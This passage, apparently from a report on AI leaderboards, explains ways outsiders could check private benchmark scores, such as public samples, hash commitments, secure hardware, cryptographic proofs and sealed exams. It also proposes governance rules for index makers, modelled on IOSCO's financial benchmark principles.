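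A model that gets 60% of the questions right, gets 12% wrong and declines the rest has the same net score, 48, as one that gets 70% right and 22% wrong. If the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, the first model's rate is 30% and the second's is 73%. The first model's results would add 9.5 points to the index and the second's would add 8.3, a difference larger than the gap between the top two models on the index.

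### Running the public sample

When an owner has released a public subset, outsiders can run a model on it and compare the result with the private score. The typical error from having only a sample of questions is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of questions. The first public sample of AA-Omniscience had 600 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.25/600), or about 2 percentage points, so the sample would place its score within about 4 points either way.

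Smaller samples are much less useful. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks across four business projects, or about 23 each. A pass rate from one extra project of that size would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

Artificial Analysis "recalibrated" the current public sample of AA-Omniscience so that its results are consistent with the private set. A match between the public and private scores at launch therefore shows that outsiders can reproduce the prompts and the grading, but it is little evidence that the private scores are right. Suppose Artificial Analysis had mistakenly given a model 55% on the private questions when the model deserved 50%. It would then have picked public questions on which the model gets 55%, and anyone who ran them would have reproduced the wrong score. A match would be stronger evidence if Artificial Analysis had drawn the sample at random.

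Later models are a better test, because Artificial Analysis couldn't have used their results to pick the sample. If a new model scores 58% on 600 public questions and 50% on the 3,000 private ones, the gap is unlikely to be luck, which would typically produce a difference of only about 2 points. The developer has probably trained on the public sample, which doesn't harm the private ranking. The opposite result, 50% on the public questions and 58% on the private ones, would be more worrying, because a leak of the private questions or generous grading could produce it.

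### Sealing a test with a hash

An owner can prove that it didn't alter a private test by committing to it in advance. Cruz and Aji want this for their one-off exam, but it would work just as well for a test that stays in use for months:

1. The owner puts the questions, answers and grading rules in a file and adds a long random string, the salt.
2. It publishes a hash of the file before it tests any model.
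3. When it retires the test, it publishes the file, including the salt.
4. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash.

With a good hash function, nobody can find a second file that gives the same hash. The salt prevents guessing. Without it, a developer that knew the wording of a multiple-choice question could hash it with each of the four possible answers and see which hash matched.

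A matching hash takes almost no effort to produce and rules out some kinds of tampering, such as an owner quietly dropping the questions that a favoured model failed. However, it doesn't show whether the answer key is correct or who has read the file. An owner could also publish hashes of several versions and later reveal the most convenient one, so it has to announce which hash belongs to which version of the index.

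A hash of a test doesn't cover the results. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to also log and hash everything that goes into and comes out of a model. If an index maker published a hash of the models' answers and grades with its ranking, readers could check the grading once the test was retired.

### Opening a few questions at a time

With a hash tree, the owner can reveal individual questions before the test retires and prove that they belong to the committed test.

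For a test with four questions, the owner salts and hashes each one, giving h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄, and h₁₂ and h₃₄ to get the root, and publishes only the root. To open question 3, it reveals the question, its answer and salt, and the hashes h₄ and h₁₂. The checker can then compute h₃, h₃₄ and the root in turn, and learns nothing about the other questions. For a test with 3,000 questions, the owner supplies only 12 hashes with each question it opens.

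This would have helped when Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000. If it had published a root for the old version, it could have revealed only the questions it dropped or corrected. Critics could then have counted the faulty ones and verified that they had been in the test.

An auditor can also estimate the quality of a whole test from random questions. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, describe an audit in which the owner commits to every question, the auditor picks some at random, and the test passes only if all of them are good. If a share α of the questions is good and the auditor opens k of them, the chance of passing is about

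α^k

If 95% of a test's questions are good, the chance that 100 questions opened at random are all good is 0.6%. A test that passes this check therefore probably has more than 95% good questions.

The guarantee depends on the auditor recognising a bad question, which can be hard. OpenAI needed several engineers per task to judge SWE-bench Verified. If the auditor notices only half of the faults, a test with 5% faulty questions has an 8% chance of passing. The auditor also has to open a larger share of a small test. If five of AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks were faulty, an auditor who opened 30 would miss all five 13% of the time. To reduce that chance to below 3%, the auditor would have to open about half of the tasks.

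The random choice also has to come after the commitment, and from someone other than the owner. If the root itself determined which questions to open, an owner with 5% faulty questions could keep changing the salts until the 100 selected questions were all good. That would take about 170 tries on average, which is a trivial amount of computing.

Rajore and colleagues point out that even when an audit is honest, the owner can show the auditor a good test and then run the models on a different one. Preventing this requires some proof that the evaluation used the committed questions.

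### Running the test in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. The developer encrypts its model and the test's owner encrypts the questions, so that only the protected hardware can decrypt them and neither side sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test, releases the score, and signs a statement containing hashes of the model, the test and the code. Anyone can check the signature using the hardware maker's public key.

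In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. The prototype ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits, which produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. Most of the 48-fold difference in price came from running without a GPU, since the same setup without protection still cost $2.61. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed version 58.9%, so the signed score was for a weaker model.

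Protected GPUs have largely removed this problem. Rajore and colleagues found that Llama2-7B took only 1% more time per question on a protected Nvidia H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that protection reduced throughput on the newer B200 by 1–3% when the system was well configured, and by 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their 1–3% figure is close to the earlier result.

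Getting everyone to agree is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to load their most valuable models onto hardware they don't control, and trust its maker. Researchers have broken some of the protections in this kind of hardware before. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can rely on a maker they trust. But this also gives thieves more chances, because breaking any one system could expose the model or the questions.

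This method would work well for AutomationBench-AA, because a program grades it by checking the final state of the simulated apps. But AA-Briefcase uses Claude, GPT and Gemini as judges, and they have to read the tasks, so the questions would still reach the developers unless all three judges also ran in protected hardware.

A signed score could help with two of the problems on Chatbot Arena. In the prototype's design, the hardware publishes each signed result in a public log. If every test run had to appear in the log, readers could count how many versions each developer had tried. Users could also send prompts to a model in protected hardware and receive a signed confirmation that it is the model that earned the score. That would have shown that the Llama 4 model Meta entered on the leaderboard differed from the one it released publicly.

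None of this improves the test. The signature would be just as valid if the test were full of wrong answers or if an index maker had designed it to favor a client.

### Computing on encrypted questions

Cryptography can keep both the model and the questions secret without special hardware. In secure multi-party computation, the developer's computer and the test owner's computer exchange messages that look random and jointly work out the score. Rajore and colleagues tried this with Llama2-7B on a public test of 5,153 questions. Each question took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times the usual 0.053 seconds. The whole test would take about 18 hours and require the two computers to exchange about 199 terabytes of data.

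Their timings came from samples of only 100 tokens. If an agent used a million tokens on one long business task, and the time grew only in proportion, the task would take 34 hours with a model this small. The same work would normally take about nine minutes.

The fast version also assumes that both sides follow the protocol and do nothing worse than try to see each other's private data. That assumption is hard to justify for a developer suspected of cheating. Stricter protocols exist for participants who might deviate, but they require more computation.

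### Proving that a model gave the answers

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show that a model with secret weights had reached a stated score, but the questions in their method were public.

A proof can stop a developer from secretly substituting a better model, but it doesn't stop the questions from leaking, which is an important limitation for a private test. Whoever produces the proof has to run the model on the questions, and for a closed model that is the developer. With an open-weight model, the index maker could run the model and produce the proof itself.

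Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a reply came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes FlashProve's proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply, which may be enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for an essay or a computer program. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard.

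Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply. For Qwen2.5-32B, a proof of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. Proving all 3,000 replies in a test the size of AA-Omniscience would take about 77 hours and cost about $190, if each question and answer fitted within that length. That is affordable, although the proofs would fill nearly 400 gigabytes. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs, or just over six runs of a 3,000-question test, would reveal a closed model's weights.

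Both systems prove results for a modified model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary AI calculations can come out slightly differently from run to run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The modified versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. An error of that size is tolerable when comparing models 10 points apart, but it could reverse a one-point lead if every test in an index shifted by as much.

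Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids the modified model by checking random pieces of the calculation as the provider ran it. This takes less computing, but at the default settings a provider could skip or falsify just under half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of a model's layers, and it has been run on a model as large as Llama-2-70B, though only once.

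| Work | Method | Largest model | Cost compared with an ordinary run | Does the developer see the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajore and colleagues | Secure hardware with a GPU | Llama2-7B | 1% more time | No |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Secure hardware without a GPU | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 48 times the price per token | No |
| Rajore and colleagues | Multi-party computation | Llama2-7B | 230 times the time | No |
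| Solberg | Proof, not zero-knowledge | Qwen2.5-32B | 41–50 times the time | Yes, if it runs the model |
| Anthropic | Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick | 71–93 times the time to process a prompt | Yes, if it runs the model |

The last figure is the one Song gives for FlashProve. Other systems vary even more, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found published slowdowns from about 10 to 1,000 times. For private tests, protected GPUs currently look much more practical than cryptography, if people are willing to trust the hardware.

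### Exams that become public afterwards

Organisers need much less technology if the secrecy ends on a known date. Cruz and Aji propose an exam whose tasks become public afterwards. One set of software runs every model, and each developer has to commit to its entry in advance, so it can't enter 27 versions and publish the best one. People who write tasks can't enter models. If the organisers find a scoring error during the exam, they have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry.

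Publishing the tasks lets readers find errors that the organisers missed. Cruz and Aji cite a cleaned-up version of the maths test GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Faulty questions had hidden this difference, and people could find it only because the test was public.

Closed models remain a weak point. The organisers can rerun an open-weight model from a stored copy, but for a closed one they depend on the developer's promise that the version behind its service hasn't changed. Under Cruz and Aji's sample rules, the organisers would release only summary logs for closed models. A member of the small committee that holds the tasks could also leak them before the exam, and the published hash would still match.

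Wohnig and colleagues want a continuous version, PeerBench, and have put a prototype online. Many contributors write questions and commit to their hashes. The system later reveals a random subset of the questions so other contributors can check them. Contributors with a good record get more influence over the scores, and those who cheat face penalties. Each round, the system retires a fixed share of the questions and replaces them with new ones.

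If the retired questions are a random selection, readers can also use them to estimate the error rate among the questions still in use. For example, if the owner retires 300 of 3,000 questions and reviewers find faults in 15 of them, the error rate among the remaining 2,700 is probably between 2% and 8%. The estimate fails if the owner chooses which questions to retire. Artificial Analysis removed AA-Omniscience questions because they were too easy or already public, so those questions wouldn't be typical of the rest.

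Having many contributors limits the damage any one of them can do, but doesn't eliminate it. If one contributor supplies 5% of the questions and leaks them to a developer, a model that would otherwise get half of them right gains 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to put it first when the top scores are close. The random checks wouldn't catch this, because the leaked questions may be excellent.

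### Whether other rankings agree

Outsiders can also compare a private test with other measurements. A common way to do this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. For example, CAISI reported results for seven models on the private PortBench and the public SWE-bench Verified. Three models have the same rank on both tests and the ranks of the other four differ by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is 4 and the correlation is 0.93.

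That is good evidence that the private test ranks models in roughly the right order, but it says little about which of two closely matched models is better. Two rankings of 100 models that differ only in the order of the top two have a correlation of 0.99999. CAISI's two tests give conflicting results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 despite their high correlation.

To corroborate a narrow lead, outsiders have to compare those two models specifically. Version 5 includes two public tests with published scores for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus gains 0.4 index points over Astra on HLE-Diamond and loses 0.6 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which leaves it 0.2 points behind. These results don't support Opus's one-point lead, but a deficit that small doesn't count against it either.

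Agreement between two composite indices is harder to interpret, because they may include the same tests. Suppose that two indices give a share s of their weight to the same tests, and that the rest of each index measures something unrelated. If the shared and unshared parts vary equally between models, the correlation between the two indices' scores is

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

Two indices that share half their weight correlate at 0.5 even if the remaining halves are unrelated, and the correlation rises to 0.69 if they share 60%. Any error in a shared test also shifts both indices in the same direction, so they can agree on a wrong ranking.

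Outsiders could check Artificial Analysis's composite against Epoch AI's, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To make the comparison fair, they would first have to remove every test the two share. They would also have to trace where the scores come from, since Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode 1.1 results from Cognition's leaderboard.

Comparing separate runs of the same test is more informative, but only about the effects of how evaluators ran it. The data company Surge AI, which created the GDP.pdf test, gives models the original PDF files and uses a Gemini model as judge. Artificial Analysis extracts the text, adds page images and uses a GPT model as judge. It warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. If both runs rank the models in the same order, the choice of judge and file format probably didn't determine the ranking. But a faulty question would affect both runs, and to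 catch that, someone has to write new questions on the same subject.

The table compares how well each method deals with five threats to a ranking.

| Method | Altered test | Faulty answer key | Leak | Favoured client | Chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | No help | No help | No help | Catches favours in the averaging | Shows the effect of other weights |
| Public subset | No help | Reveals faults in the sample only | A later gap in scores may reveal it | A later gap in scores may reveal it | No help |
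| Commitment, opened at retirement | Detects it | Readers can find faults afterwards | No help | Reveals unfair grading if the answers and grades were committed too | Detects later changes if the weights were committed too |
| Random openings from a hash tree | Detects it if the evaluation used the committed test | Estimates the share of faulty questions | No help | No help | No help |
| Secure hardware | Detects it if the test was committed | No help | Keeps questions from the developer | Prevents false scores, but not a test that suits the client | No help |
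| Multi-party computation | Detects it only with extra proofs | No help | Keeps questions from the developer | Prevents false scores only with extra proofs | No help |
| Proof of the model's answers | Detects it if the test was committed | No help | No help with closed models | Prevents false answers, but not a test that suits the client | No help |
| Sealed exam with later release | Detects it | Readers can find faults afterwards | Prevents it if the organisers keep the secret | Readers can check the tasks and grading afterwards | Prevents changes after the results are known |
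| Corroboration | May reveal a large effect | May reveal a large effect | May reveal a large effect | May reveal a large effect | Shows whether the order survives other choices |

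## Rules for running and auditing an index

Most of those checks require the index maker's cooperation, which it can withdraw at any time. Publishers of financial benchmarks and country rankings have faced the same problem, some of them after a scandal, and several of the rules adopted in response would suit an AI leaderboard.

### Two discredited indices

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of the interest rates at which large banks reported they could borrow from one another. Lenders around the world used it to set payments on loans. These banks also held contracts whose value depended on the average, so they could profit from misreporting. US and British regulators fined three banks over $2.6 billion between June 2012 and February 2013.

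The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international body of financial regulators, then published *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), which makes 19 recommendations for the "administrators" that run benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's index differs from Libor because the company runs the tests itself instead of relying on scores that developers report. But developers still decide which models to offer the company before release, and some are its customers.

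The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2020 people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data, and the Bank abandoned the ranking in September 2021. A law firm hired by the Bank concluded that pressure from senior officials had led staff to change China's figures. The method was public, but nobody could have found the changes by recalculating the rankings. IOSCO's principles address this kind of problem with a whistleblowing procedure and records that administrators keep for five years.

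The table matches eight practices for an AI index with the faults they address.

| Practice | Fault it addresses | Closest IOSCO principle |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice and a fixed schedule for changes | Changing tests because of particular results | 12 (changes to the method) |
| Old and new versions run side by side | Confusing a change of tests with a change in the models | 13 (transition) |
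| Published sensitivity of ranks to weights | Treating a near-tie as a clear win | None |
| Equal access to pre-release testing | Publishing the luckiest of many versions | None |
| Statements of income from ranked developers | Hidden reasons to favour a customer | 3 (conflicts of interest) |
| An independent auditor who can read the private tests | Wrong answers and unfair grading | 17 (audits) |
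| A route for disputing scores | Errors that the index maker has missed | 16 (complaints) |
| Retirement and release of old questions | Leaks, and faults that outsiders can't see | None |

IOSCO says each administrator should disclose once a year how far it follows the principles and explain any departures. A small organisation can do less if it gives its reasons, and an index maker with few staff could do the same.

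### Changing the tests

Under IOSCO's principles, an administrator defines in advance what counts as a material change. Before making one, it publishes its reasons and gives users time to comment, then publishes a summary of the comments with its replies.

Artificial Analysis publishes its reasons, weights and version history, but it is weaker at giving notice of changes. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on the same day that Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its index, which gave the test a weight of 15%. Outsiders had no time to study the new test before it affected the ranking.

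Index publishers should announce changes to a test's scale as well as changes to its weight. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to adjust how it converts AA-Briefcase ratings into index points as models improve. If it stretched the scale from 500–2500 to 500–3000 and kept the test's weight at 15%, Claude Opus 5.5 would lose 1.9 index points, and every gap between models on that test would shrink by a fifth.

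Advance notice gives developers time to train for the new kind of task. But they all get the same amount of time, and the index maker can describe a test without revealing its questions.

A fixed schedule stops the index maker from choosing when to change the tests. If they change every quarter regardless of the results, the index maker can't give a famous model with a disappointing score a second chance that an unknown model wouldn't get.

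The main objection to a fixed schedule is that it can leave a compromised test in the index. Suppose a test with a weight of 10% leaks the day after an update, and one developer's next model gains 20 points on it. The model's index score rises by two points, enough to decide first place, and stays inflated until the next update, up to three months later.

One compromise is to let the index maker remove a test between scheduled dates but not add one, and to scale up the remaining weights in proportion. The maker then can't choose a replacement after seeing the current results, but could still influence the ranking by choosing which test to remove. Removing HLE-Diamond would shrink Opus's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra to about 0.7 points, while removing CritPt would widen it to about 2.3. The maker therefore has to put the grounds for removal in writing beforehand, for example a confirmed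 leak or a top score above 95%.

### Old and new versions side by side

IOSCO suggests that, where feasible, administrators keep an old benchmark running for a set period after its replacement appears. In finance, this mainly gives existing contracts time to expire. For an AI index, the overlap would show which changes in rank come from the tests rather than the models, such as when a new model leads on the old version but trails on the new one.

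Artificial Analysis gave some comparisons with version 4.3 when it launched version 5, including the wider gap between closed and open-weight models. It could provide a fuller overlap by scoring every new model on both versions for a few months. This would be expensive, because Opus at maximum effort costs about $10 per index task. But Artificial Analysis still runs some of the material it has dropped, including GDPval-AA and the full set of 70 CritPt problems, so it wouldn't have to pay extra for all of the old version.

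It also launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models' capability over time "on one continuous scale". Readers need such a scale because a score of 58 in version 5 doesn't mean the same as 58 in version 4.

Putting different tests on one scale generally requires some models scored on both the old and new tests, and the choice of models can affect the conversion. Between low and maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points in version 4.3 and 29 in version 5, which makes one old point worth about 1.5 new ones. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 and 20, which makes one old point worth two. A 10-point improvement in version 5 therefore equals about 7 old points by Sonnet's conversion and 5 by Sol's. Averaging across many models would give a steadier conversion, but it would not fit every model.

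A continuous scale helps a reader compare a model from January with one from December. It doesn't show whether a change of tests put one current model ahead of another, so it can't fully replace an overlap between versions.

### Publishing how much the weights matter

People who build country rankings have long had a standard way to test their choices. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission, includes robustness and sensitivity analysis among the steps for building an index. It compares how countries rank on a technology index under different weighting methods. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since built many of the handbook's recommendations into the COIN Tool, which index makers can use to examine their own rankings.

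*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such an examination, described as an independent pre-audit, but doesn't name the auditor. The index ranks 135 countries, giving 60% of the weight to government policy on AI, 30% to background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to the work of civil society groups.

The pre-audit produced 47 alternative rankings. Combining seven ways of putting the data on a common scale, three sets of weights and two kinds of average gives 42 of them. The other five use only the order of the countries, not the size of the gaps between them.

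The middle of the ranking was much less stable than the top and bottom, which hardly moved. Norway came first throughout its published range. China, ranked 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th. About a third of countries shifted by more than ten places even when the pre-audit was limited to linear methods, which are closest to the official one.

Replacing the official weights with equal ones changed countries' positions more than changing the scale did. Switching to geometric averages, which multiply scores together and so penalise uneven results, changed them most. A model that scores 80 in coding and 20 in writing has an ordinary average of 50, which beats a model that scores 45 in both. Its geometric average is √(80 × 20) = 40, which is below the other model's 45. Artificial Analysis uses ordinary averages, and that choice can matter as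 much as the weights.

The published ranges leave out geometric averages and each country's best and worst rank. Adeleke and colleagues argue that this makes the ranges easier to interpret and keeps them close to the index's own method, but a reader who doubts that method would want the wider ranges.

The pre-audit also found that one indicator was somewhat redundant and could have had less weight. The team kept the weights equal for simplicity and ease of communication. The pre-audit wasn't binding, but readers can now see the finding and decide whether the team's reason is good enough.

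Artificial Analysis could publish similar ranges for its models. From the published scores, Astra beats Opus by an average of 6.8 points in science, and Opus beats Astra by an average of 3.6 points across the other three categories. If w is the weight on science and the other categories share the rest equally, the two models tie when

3.6(1 − w) = 6.8w

which gives a weight of about 35%, compared with the official 25%. But the total scores are rounded, so the true answer could be anywhere from about 25% to 42%. The index maker has the exact scores and could settle the question at almost no cost.

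### Income and early access

IOSCO asks administrators to disclose material conflicts of interest, including those from their other businesses. It also recommends separate reporting lines where appropriate, and pay that doesn't depend on the level of the benchmark. For Artificial Analysis, this would mean that the people who sell services to developers don't also choose the tests and weights. IOSCO accepts that full separation may be impractical for a small staff, but then expects the administrator to explain what it does instead.

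This kind of disclosure is not yet normal in AI testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit conflicts of interest and how much access the evaluator had. One exception is SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. It states in every public report whether it received funding, and it refuses any payment that depends on the results.

An index maker with many customers would have to disclose how much each one pays as well as its name. A developer that provides 30% of the index maker's income could threaten its survival, while one that provides 2% has little influence. Customers may object that disclosing a contract could reveal an unreleased model. The index maker could instead disclose the contract when the model comes out, which is also when readers first see the model's score.

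Some critics want limits as well as disclosure. The forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* argues that no evaluator should depend on a single funder or give AI companies seats on its board.

Early access needs a different remedy, because a developer can benefit from it without paying anything. The index maker could publish how many versions of each model it scored before release, or set the same limit for everyone. A limit of three versions would cut the average gain from run-to-run luck to about 0.4 index points, from about 0.8 with ten. This would reduce, but not remove, the disadvantage for developers that can afford only one version.

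### An auditor who can read the tests

An IOSCO audit mainly checks whether the administrator follows its own published method. The auditor can be internal, but serious conflicts of interest call for an external one. Such an audit could catch a changed score or a model that got extra attempts, but not a wrong answer key that the administrator applied to every model as promised.

Finding wrong answers takes far more work because experts have to review the questions. OpenAI had five engineers check each SWE-Bench Pro task. If five engineers each spent two hours on each of FrontierCode's 132 tasks, the review would take 1,320 hours, about a quarter of the minimum time spent writing them. At $100 an hour, it would cost $132,000, as much as Artificial Analysis would earn in a year from 11 subscriptions at its lowest advertised price. Reviewing a random third of the tasks would cost $44,000.

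Every new private test needs its own review, so frequent updates would multiply the cost of reviewing. This is another reason to update the index less often.

The auditor would also need permission from several organisations, because half of the private weight in version 5 comes from tests that others own or grade. Under IOSCO's principles, an administrator remains responsible for the whole benchmark and should have written arrangements with any outside party that helps produce it. An index maker could therefore refuse to include a private test unless its owner agreed to an audit.

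Each additional person who reads the private tests could leak them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, suggests confidentiality agreements and restrictions on taking copies off the premises. It also warns that a company with too much control over the evaluators' notes can undermine their independence. An index maker that could edit its auditor's findings would create the same problem.

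Auditors can grow too close to the organisations they check, especially if those organisations hire and pay them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators to reduce this risk. But rotation makes the tests harder to keep secret, because with a new firm every year, five firms would have read them after five years. Changing auditors every two or three years would be a reasonable compromise for tests that stay in use that long.

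Rotating auditors doesn't change who pays them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments. A similar fund could pay for leaderboard audits, so that no auditor relied on the index maker for its next contract. The money would still come from the largest developers, who might share an interest in tests that make smaller rivals look weak, even though they compete with each other.

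### Disputed scores and old questions

IOSCO recommends a written complaints policy and a published procedure for handling error reports, including when the administrator will revise a figure. A developer who suspects a mistake on a private test can't see the question to check. The auditor could read the question and the model's answer, then report only whether the grade was right.

A complaints process can favor large developers, which have more staff to look for mistakes. Suppose two models are each marked wrong on 20 of the 1,000 questions on HLE-Diamond because the answer keys are wrong. If only one developer complains and the index maker corrects only that developer's score, its model gains 2 points on the test and 0.2 on the index. Regrading every model after each correction prevents much of this bias. Artificial Analysis did this when it changed the grading of CritPt and SciCode.

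Some bias would remain even then, because developers have no reason to report wrong answers that the grader accepted. The auditor would have to look for those without waiting for a complaint.

Releasing retired questions lets outsiders help look for errors in the test. If Artificial Analysis published the questions it removed from AA-Omniscience, with the old answers and the reasons for each correction, readers could judge how carefully it had maintained the test.

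Developers would also learn more about the style of the questions still in use, and the owner would have to keep writing new ones. Both drawbacks are small for a test with 3,000 short questions. They are much larger for AA-Briefcase, where retiring one of the four business projects would remove about a quarter of the tasks.

### Rules written for AI evaluation

Government bodies and evaluators have begun to write standards for AI testing, but none of those below binds commercial leaderboards. In January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists third-party evaluators among the guide's intended readers, so the guide is relevant to Artificial Analysis.

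AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, comes closer to the practices listed above. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, says AEF-1 asks evaluators to get enough access to the model, minimise conflicts of interest, keep control of their analysis and be open about methods and results.

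SecureBio has added its own rules. It shares some tasks with nobody outside the organization, and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the rest. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tell which tasks to work on. An index maker could adopt all of these rules, but SecureBio designed them for assessing the risks of individual models, and they don't cover weights, rankings or version changes.

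Other guidance has similar gaps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) has the backing of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It does not cover how evaluators build their own tests or how to evaluate agents, so AA-Briefcase is outside its scope for both reasons. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, covers outside assessments of safety-critical capabilities and safeguards. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is broader and proposes that evaluators disclose their methods, uncertainty and possible conflicts of interest.

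Voluntary rules can still have an effect. IOSCO later reviewed how a sample of administrators had applied its principles and found a "significant market reaction", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reports on review of implementation of principles for financial benchmarks* (2015). But those administrators had just seen regulators impose large fines, and Britain had made it a crime to give misleading figures for Libor. By contrast, an AI index maker that ignores good practice mainly risks its reputation.

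The case for binding rules would be stronger if governments relied on these rankings. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. If a regulator used a commercial index for that purpose, a one-point error could have legal consequences for a developer.

Governments can also run private tests. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment, much as it has long done for face recognition. The first three tasks are all image analysis, so the results can't yet confirm rankings for coding, science or office work.
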